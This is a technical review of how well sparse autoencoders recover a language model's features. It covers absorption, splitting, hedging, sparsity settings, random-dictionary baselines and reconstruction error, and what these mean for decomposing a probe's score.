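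The theorem doesn't show that the gap is large. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, trained a set of artificial feature directions together with a TopK encoder, using the true feature values as targets. The recovered values predicted the activations of a second network with the same features almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions for compressed sensing. SAEs trained on activations alone only partly succeeded. So a one-pass encoder can work well when the directions suit it, and much of the difficulty is learning without the true values.

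### Conditions under which SAEs recover the features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when the best possible SAE recovers the true features. Their simplified SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same vectors in the encoder and decoder. They also assume that overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of 2022. Under these assumptions, an SAE with the true directions is optimal, but its latent values are usually wrong. The errors in this model come from the encoder and not, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' account, from the dictionary.

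One of their examples has three directions at 120 degrees to each other and feature values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, missing two of the three features. Sparse coding with non-negative values would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation exactly but still differs from the true values. The three directions add up to zero, so the 0.3 shared by all three features cancels out in the activation. No decoder could recover it, so the SAE is responsible only for the rest of the loss.

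Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE fully recovers the features when each feature's probability of being zero approaches 1 and the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. Almost every nonzero activation then contains just one feature, so no other feature can interfere with it. This condition is much stronger than most features being inactive. In the earlier illustration with 100 of a million features active, the average feature is almost always zero, but 100 features still interfere with one another on every token.

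One proposal for less extreme sparsity is to give less weight to the reconstruction error in dimensions that mix many features. This raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers of Pythia-160M. But latents can be easier to describe without being closer to the model's own features.

### Training on some combinations and testing on others

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested recovery on familiar features in new combinations, where probes and SAEs seem most likely to fail. Their smallest case also has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. In training, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3. The out-of-distribution test pairs feature 1 with feature 3. The task is to predict whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5.

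Their formula for a probe's accuracy applies to directions 120 degrees apart, with the first twice as long as the others. A probe with the score 2f1 − f3 and a threshold of 1 makes no errors in training, because features 1 and 3 never occur together there. In the OOD test, feature 3 lowers the score and the probe misses half of the positive cases, so its accuracy drops from 100 to 75 percent.

Sparse coding solves this case because the directions surround the origin. Every activation lies between exactly two neighbouring directions, so only one pair of features can explain it. (In the earlier three-direction example, sparse coding fails when features 1 and 3 are both active because a2 lies between a1 and a3.) An SAE failed on the new pair. Adding a layer to its encoder made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE still assigned activations from the new pair to the training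 pairs.

The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 features, typically with at most 10 active on each example. Active features had random values between 0 and 1, and a fixed matrix mapped them linearly to fewer dimensions. The main methods were:

| Method | Source of the dictionary | How it computes a code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | Reads the activation directly |
| SAE | Learned together with the encoder | One pass through the encoder |
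| DL-FISTA | Learned by alternating between codes and directions | FISTA on each activation |
| Oracle | The true directions | FISTA on each activation |

To compare accuracy fairly, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on every method's codes. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned value with a true feature and averages the correlations. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery, apart from the order and scale of the features.

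The oracle's OOD accuracy was about 0.97 at every size, so the new combinations were not inherently too hard. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 0.92 and the linear probe 0.83. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3 and it did worse than the linear probe, but it did about equally badly on old and new combinations. The researchers say DL-FISTA succeeds with up to 500 features when they report this experiment, but with up to 1,000 in their conclusion. A separate test with 1,000 features supports the higher figure when no more than 10 are active.

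More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Barin-Pacela and colleagues first suspected the encoder but concluded that the dictionary was the main problem, since even a good algorithm can't find the right features if the dictionary's directions are wrong. They kept a trained SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's own output. MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with the original encoder and both replacements, whereas DL-FISTA with its own dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95.

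The codes were very poor at larger sizes. With 5,000 features and 10 active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, but only about one of them was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3 percent of them were correct.

Replacing the encoder helped a little. With 5,000 features and a better choice of λ, it raised MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while the oracle reached about 0.95.

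The TopK SAE doesn't fit the diagnosis at 100 features, because its dictionary was good and its encoder was the weaker part. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90 percent of them were close, but only about half of the latents it activated were correct. Running FISTA on its dictionary gave an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. According to the main text, the dictionary's advantage disappears at larger sizes, but according to one figure caption, the cosine similarity stays above 0.9 throughout. It is therefore unclear from the paper how much of TopK's error comes from its dictionary.

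*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives further evidence that SAEs learn poor dictionaries. In its experiments with known features, at most 3.6 percent of the true features in any run matched a learned direction of their own with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The paper presents this as a measure of the gap between what SAEs recover in practice and what is recoverable in principle.

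DL-FISTA's own decline might be due to too little data. The experiments that varied the number of features always used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 features and at most 10 active per example, the average feature appears in no more than 5 examples. When DL-FISTA succeeded with 100 features and 1,000 examples, the average feature could appear in up to 100. The researchers varied the amount of data only with 100 features, so they haven't shown that the method would still fail at 10,000 features with enough data.

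### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. But its average gain over raw activations was only 0.2 percentage points across three training runs, with a standard error of about 0.05 on each average. A later correction changed how the paper reports these error margins but not its conclusions. The gain on Pythia was equally small. With 1,000 test examples per dataset, it amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000.

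The Pythia comparison may also be unfair to SAEs because it used 50,000 training tokens, while Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. A method that needs less data would have an advantage in this comparison that it might lose in normal use.

Valentin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that SAEs do find strong solutions. They adapted K-SVD to handle millions of activations. K-SVD is a classical algorithm that alternates between computing sparse codes and updating each direction to fit the activations that use it. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, the resulting dictionaries performed about as well as SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. They take the similar performance as evidence for their conclusion because K-SVD optimises dictionaries in a completely different way.

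The two methods could also have matched because both learned wrong directions, or because the tests don't separate right directions from wrong ones. K-SVD computed its codes with matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and never revises a value once set, so other sparse coding methods may do better. Still, if SAE dictionaries on real activations were as far from the best available as they were in the synthetic experiments, a classical method with enough data should have been able to improve on them.

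### The oracle exists only in synthetic data

A sceptic can accept all of the synthetic results and still deny that they apply to language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their data so that every activation was a linear sum of a few features, and the oracle succeeded because they gave it the true directions. In a real model, nobody knows the directions, how many there are, or how many are active on a token. Some features may not be linear, and related features may overlap, as in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out that a recovery theorem applies to a model's activations only if the activations meet its assumptions, or if someone proves that recovery is still possible when they don't.

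The synthetic target was also built to be one of the features, whereas in a real model a property such as harmful intent may have no single feature.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on natural text used only data resembling the training data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. Under their theory, a better dictionary would help most on withheld combinations. Someone could test this by training a probe for one property on texts that pair the property with only some topics, then testing the probe on texts that pair it with the others. If DL-FISTA clearly beat a dense probe on those texts, the case for sparse coding would no longer depend on synthetic data.

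## Whether the latents match the model's own features

Interpreting a probe's evidence one latent at a time only makes sense if each latent fires whenever its feature is present and adds only that feature's direction. Tests of this condition use artificial data, easily labelled properties such as a word's first letter, and comparisons with dictionaries that had little chance to learn anything.

### General features that disappear into specific ones

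Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents both properties will have its "starts with S" feature active whenever its "short" feature is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that SAE training then favors absorption, in which the latent for "short" also encodes "starts with S" and the separate latent for "starts with S" stays off on that word.

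Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), "short" has the direction (0, 1), and each has value 1 when present. The activation is (1, 0) for most words that start with S and (1, 1) for "short". One SAE has a separate latent for each direction. Another SAE keeps (1, 0) as the first latent's decoder direction but changes its encoder row to (1, −1). Its second latent has the encoder row (0, 1.41) and the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71). The two SAEs give these latent values:

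| Activation | Separate latents | Sum | Absorbing latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both activations exactly, but the absorbing one has a lower sparsity penalty on "short". A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k active latents. The absorbing solution can also be reached from the other one without the loss ever rising. If the first encoder row is (1, −δ) and the second latent changes to match, the reconstruction stays exact and the penalty keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the second decoder direction grows longer as δ rises, which by itself lowers the penalty. With its length fixed at 1, the sum of the latent activations on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ rises.

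Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only with another. Absorption didn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred alone 5 percent of the time, the general feature's latent still fired alongside it, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

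They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe and found the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to it. No Gemma Scope SAE performed as well as the probes. In one SAE at layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much to the probe's score.

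The model also used the component of the "short" latent that lies along the probe's direction. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than deleting any other latent did. After the probe's direction was removed from it, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes their place. Spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, though, so the rates may not apply to features such as deception.

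In a probing study, absorption can leave the latent for a confound inactive on some inputs where the confound is present. Suppose a probe gives an unwanted weight of 0.6 to a "female" feature with direction (1, 0), and the latent for "actress" has absorbed that feature. On the word "she", the "female" latent contributes 0.6 to the score, and deleting it removes the confound. On "actress", the "female" latent is inactive and the "actress" latent contributes the 0.6 instead (1.41 × 0.71 × 0.6), so deleting the "female" latent changes nothing. A researcher could still catch this by checking every latent that makes a large contribution, whatever its name. Ranking latents by w·d_i could miss an absorbing latent that is as weakly aligned with the probe as the one for "short".

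### One feature spread over several latents

Wider SAEs often replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call splitting. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe using both latents detected the starting letter much better than a probe using one. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting mostly harmless because the specific latents are easy to find.

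Splitting can go much further. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to track which name occurs once, which occurs twice, and which came first. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could give every combination of these three attributes its own latent and represent each sentence with a single active one. It would then have no latent for "the answer is Mary", only many latents for Mary in particular combinations. Makelov and colleagues trained no SAE that wide, but they did observe SAEs splitting what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, and they reproduced this in toy models.

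A researcher who wants to remove a confound that is split across several latents has to find all of them. If a gender feature has one latent for pronouns, one for first names and one for titles, deleting the first two leaves the probe with a confound that appears only in texts with titles. The probe might then pass a test on texts without titles.

### Correlated features that share a latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features, and those features are correlated, it merges parts of them into the same latent. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold in language models, and they suspect this merging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods.

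The reconstruction loss causes latents to merge features that occur together. Suppose features 1 and 3 have orthogonal directions, and each has value 1 when present. An SAE has a latent that fires whenever feature 1 is present, but it has no latent left for feature 3, which is present in 60 percent of those cases. If the latent adds only feature 1's direction, (1, 0), the expected squared error is 0.6. If it adds the average activation, (1, 0.6), the error falls to 0.24.

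That vector is the same as the contaminated difference-of-means probe in the earlier example. On a token with both features, the probe scores 1.6, and the SAE attributes 1.36 of this to one latent. A researcher who names that latent after feature 1 will conclude that the probe is nearly clean. But correlations in the SAE's training data have contaminated the latent, just as correlations in the labelled data contaminated the probe.

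Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, and absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so researchers can't avoid both by changing the width alone.

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from five orthogonal features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents gained a negative component.

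Negative components may be the bigger problem in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative "Harry Potter" component. Deleting that latent to remove a confound would also shift the score of any probe sensitive to Harry Potter.

In a larger simulation, with 50 features and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited both a trained SAE and the correct one to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88). They prove that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction loss, so training would move away from it even if it started there. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

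The true L0 of a language model is unknown. The researchers propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their simulations. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes on a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200, on more than 100 of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

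The two measures agree, which is encouraging, but good probing performance doesn't prove that the latents are correct. The curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one. There may be no single best L0, because at 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

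### Concepts that become harder to separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested the effect of correlation on real activations. They generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar let them set how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and several SAE designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well the best single latent, or the probe's score, tracked each concept on separate test sentences.

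Probes did much better than SAEs at every level of correlation. The scores of probes and most other methods stayed about the same until the correlation reached 0.5, then declined. The best SAE design, a contrastive one, continued to score well until the two values always occurred together. Public SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as most of those trained on the generated sentences.

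SAEs scored lower mostly because they split each concept across many latents. Probes kept improving until they had at least 10 latents, but few latents responded to more than one of the four concepts. This helps anyone who wants to delete a confound without damaging the target, as long as they find all of the confound's latents. However, the test covers only four concepts, so a latent that responds to one of them might also respond to an unlabelled concept.

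When Mueller and colleagues steered the model with a single latent, they usually changed several concepts, even with SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated. A latent that responds to only one concept may therefore still affect others when it is edited. This matters for methods such as SHIFT, which delete latents while the model is running. Subtracting a latent's contribution from a probe at the same layer avoids the problem, because the rest of the model plays no part in the score.

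### Known features that SAEs fail to find

Absorption and hedging depend on relations between features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed those relations and still found that SAEs recovered the features poorly. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and each SAE was given the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

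They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in a hierarchy. They counted a feature as found if a decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, the three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9 percent, so the data contained enough information to learn the directions. TopK had also learned good directions in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' smaller experiments.

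The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in language. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. A probe may well rely on a rare feature, such as the formatting of one source in its training data, and an SAE might not have a latent for it.

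This test is difficult because 20 of 3,200 features are active in only 100 dimensions. Nonlinear recovery needs roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, which is about 101 here if the constant is set to one. Features may be easier to recover from a language model's activations, or harder because they are correlated. The result still shows that explained variance can't be used as a sign that an SAE has found the right features.

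### Dictionaries that depend on where training started

Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that SAE training on Gemma-2-2B seemed to make most of its progress without moving the decoder directions much. After 5 percent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions had barely changed from their random starting values. If directions stay close to where they started, a different random seed will produce a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose that reports this result, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

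The choice of dictionary also affects how finely the units are divided. Chanin and colleagues, in their work on absorption, report that Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A researcher who finds the "Einstein" latent in a probe's score can't tell from its name which of these parts the probe is using.

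Even when two dictionaries differ in their individual latents, a group of latents can span the same subspace in both. The separate and absorbing SAEs for "short" have different second latents, but the two decoder directions span the same plane in each SAE. Deleting both latents removes the whole activation (1, 1) in both SAEs. Deleting only the second leaves (1, 0) in the separate SAE and nothing in the absorbing one. Similarly, no single latent in the SAEs of Mueller and colleagues matched a concept well, but a linear readout of all the latents could recover the four concepts almost perfectly.

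A conclusion about a probe is therefore safer if it concerns a group of related latents and holds across SAEs trained with several seeds. For example, the conclusion that a probe relies partly on gender might hold even if the gender latents differ from one SAE to the next.

### Near-random dictionaries with good scores

To find out how much the usual tests of SAEs depend on learning the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and one could train its decoder directions only as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They trained all of them on 500 million tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

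| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe scores are accuracies. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces selected latents in an activation. For example, it replaces latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. Automatic descriptions of latents were also about equally accurate, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting values.

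Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the handicapped versions match the trained ones is somewhat too strong. With five latents, the trained SAE's accuracy is 0.35 above chance (0.5), compared with 0.30 for the best handicapped version. Across their models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The version with the best causal editing score also isn't very close to random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that value, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restriction prevents a perfect match with most features but still allows substantial learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the causal editing score dropped to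 0.55.

Even so, an SAE with fixed random decoder directions came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on the one-latent probe. This is possible because the encoder can learn to make a latent fire on a recognisable concept whatever the latent's decoder direction, d_i, is. This is a serious problem for splitting a probe's score into contributions from each latent, since each contribution also depends on d_i. An accurate description of when the latent fires doesn't show that d_i is the direction in which the model represents that concept.

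Dictionary size also helps the handicapped versions, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will predict almost any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by comparing each latent with an artificial copy that has similar correlations but no connection to the label. With a target of at most 10 percent false discoveries, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M as predictors of sentiment in film reviews. It approximates the latents' values with a normal distribution, which fits poorly because the values are often exactly zero. Like the simpler selection rules, it would also select a latent for a confound as easily as one for sentiment.

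### An editing test that trained dictionaries win

Makelov and colleagues found a clearer advantage for trained dictionaries with a test designed for a single task. They first built a dictionary from labels for the sentences about Mary and John. To do this, they averaged GPT-2 Small's activations over all sentences that shared a particular name or word order, then subtracted the overall average. They used this dictionary as a standard for how well a dictionary could control the model's behavior on the task.

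They then tried to turn the activations for one sentence into those for another that differed in one attribute, such as the name of the person receiving the drink. Each edit could remove one latent and add one. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did when the researchers inserted the second sentence's real activations. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because replacing all of it would succeed without separating the attribute from the rest of the sentence.

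TopK SAEs trained on these sentences came close to the dictionary built from labels, while SAEs of the original ReLU design did markedly worse. When Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values, it did significantly worse still. So training the decoder does help an SAE find directions that matter to the model's behavior.

The limit of two latents probably explains much of the difference from RAVEL, which trains a mask to choose any number of latents to swap. A large set of random directions can approximate almost any change to an activation, but two rarely can. A probing study that names a handful of latents needs the precision that the stricter, two-latent test measures.

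Makelov and colleagues trained the successful SAEs on activations from the task itself, where only a few attributes vary. A researcher with an unknown confound won't have this advantage. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did even worse at editing than ReLU SAEs trained on the task.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

To find a feature's latent, researchers often look for the one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. They get the feature's direction by training a probe or, in a simulation, use the true one. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether latents chosen this way fire when the feature is present.

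Bal trained a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions, then trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with k = 4 and a poor one with k = 13. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 best-matching latents never fired when their feature was present. The paper says this happened for 77 percent of the features that passed the usual standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.9, but only one of the 17 passed it. A second run with a stricter procedure gives a fairer picture. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed and 2 of their latents never fired. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed and 3 latents never fired.

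All five latents were silent for the same reason. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine similarity. It matched one feature to a latent that pointed the opposite way, with a similarity of −0.9997, and fired only for the other feature in the pair. Keeping the sign would have exposed all five mismatches. The matching also considered only one latent per feature, so the SAE may have had another latent that pointed the right way and matched slightly less well.

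Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, with 8 positive and 8 negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the best match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is more worrying.

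Deleting one of these silent latents to remove a confound would not change the probe's score, so a researcher might conclude that the probe didn't use the confound. An easy check is to run the SAE's encoder on texts that contain the confound and count how often the latent fires. This would also have revealed the absorption of "starts with S" if the texts had included the word "short".

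## What the decomposition leaves out

Even if every latent in a dictionary matched a feature perfectly, the dictionary could still lack some of the features that a probe uses. The reconstruction error e contains whatever the latents miss, and it adds w·e to the probe's score. Researchers usually judge the size of e by explained variance, which combines all the directions in activation space, so it can be high even when the error along the probe's single direction is large.

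### Losing a probe's signal at 95 percent explained variance

Suppose feature 2 from the three-direction example never occurs, and features 1 and 3, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), vary independently. The probe w = (1, 0.1) mostly detects feature 1 but also picks up a little of feature 3. An SAE rebuilds feature 3 exactly but has no latent for feature 1, so every rebuilt activation contains feature 1's average value.

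| Feature | Variance in the activation | Variance in the probe's score | Kept by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 5 | 5 | None |
| 3 | 95 | 0.95 | All |

The SAE explains 95 percent of the variance in the activations but only 16 percent of the variance in the probe's score (0.95 out of 5.95), and all of that 16 percent is contamination. A researcher who looked only at the latents would conclude that the probe detects feature 3.

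An SAE can lose a probe's entire signal if the probe's direction has no more variance than the SAE leaves unexplained. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the average direction has about 0.04 percent of the variance. An SAE that explains 95 percent of the variance could miss 115 such directions completely. The training loss does little to prevent this, because learning a low-variance feature barely reduces the squared error.

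A large error can also be harmless if it is nearly orthogonal to w, but checking this requires measuring w·e for the probe in question. Replacing h with its rebuilt version barely worsened the performance of Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent on familiar data, whereas w·e made up about three quarters of the score of Tiwari and colleagues' probe for cheating.

### How predictable the error is

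Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the reconstruction error has a lot of structure, so researchers may not be able to ignore it as they might random noise. They tried to predict the error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B from the original activations, using linear regression. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

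The squared length of the SAE reconstruction error was very predictable, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. The error vector itself was harder to predict, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE. The tendency of SAEs to reconstruct activations slightly too short doesn't fully explain this predictability. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the original activation h, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

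A large SAE also reconstructs poorly most of the tokens that a small SAE reconstructs poorly, so a wider dictionary may not help much on the texts where a probe's score is hardest to explain.

If a matrix B predicts the error e from the activation h, so that e ≈ Bh, then w·e ≈ (Bᵀw)·h. Part of the missing score is therefore a linear function of the activation. The researcher can compute this part easily but can't tell from it which features it comes from.

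### Wider dictionaries and the fitted floor

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the regression predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, they compared dictionaries with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Linear error shrank as the dictionaries got wider, but nonlinear error stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of variance that an SAE with W latents leaves unexplained:

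unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's output leaves 0.122 unexplained at every width. Together, the two fits divide the error as follows:

| Latents | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
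| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

The second column is the part that disappears as the dictionary grows, so Engels and colleagues attribute it to features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. Halving it requires a dictionary about nine times as wide.

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the curve continues in the same way beyond the widest dictionary tested and nonlinear error never starts to fall. At some other layers, nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. It also fell when more latents could be active. The floor of 0.186 therefore applies to one layer, one level of sparsity and one collection of SAEs, and a better training method might get below it.

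### Rare features and the SAE's own mistakes

Rare features are the simplest explanation for the part of the error that shrinks as the SAE's dictionary gets wider. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs were more likely to learn features for the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that occurred more often in text. A wider dictionary should pick up more of the rare ones.

Nonlinear error probably comes mainly from features that the SAE has but represents with slightly wrong directions or values. To test this idea, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's output as if it were a real activation, so they knew its true features. They then added noise either to that output or to the SAE's reconstruction of it. Their regression estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it may depend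 on how closely real activations resemble an SAE's output.

Two further experiments suggest that nonlinear error isn't just a collection of missing features. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for linear error, and its latents were harder to interpret. They also replaced a trained SAE's encoder with a sparse coding algorithm while keeping its dictionary. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed nonlinear error. If a better encoder doesn't help, the remaining possible causes are the dictionary's directions, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues would expect, and structure that no short list of directions can describe.

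### Dense and curved features

Some information may be spread thinly over many directions at once, and a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models this with an activation of the form

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is one fixed direction and g is a random vector spread evenly over many others. If a and b are both 1 and there are 100 other directions, v₁ has a value of 1 and each of the others typically has a value of about 0.1. Together, the 100 small values contribute as much to the squared length of h as v₁ does. An SAE whose latents fire only above 0.5 will keep v₁ and lose practically all the rest. Keeping everything would take 101 active latents for this one piece of information.

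In the paper's application, v₁ is something simple that accompanies reasoning, and g is the variation within the reasoning itself. The SAE finds only v₁. A probe trained on the same activations can use both, so splitting the probe's score into SAE latents would understate how much the probe relies on the reasoning itself.

Other features have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues mention circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Suppose an SAE has to represent points spread evenly around a circle with one active latent at a time. With eight evenly spaced latents, it explains 95 percent of the variance, but each latent covers only one arc. If two latents could be active at once, four latents in two pairs of opposite directions could rebuild every point exactly. In either case, the researcher has to recognise that several latents describe one feature.

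Curved representations can be less regular than circles. The forum post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes 2026 work by Sarfati and others, who found curved surfaces along which a model represents its estimates of a distribution's mean and variance. A few straight directions can approximate such a surface, but the error depends on where on the surface the activation lies. The decomposition may therefore seem to explain a probe well for some values of the property and badly for others.

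### Features spread across layers

A model may also build up a feature over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer then has access to only an unfinished part of it, which may be too weak or irregular to get its own latent.

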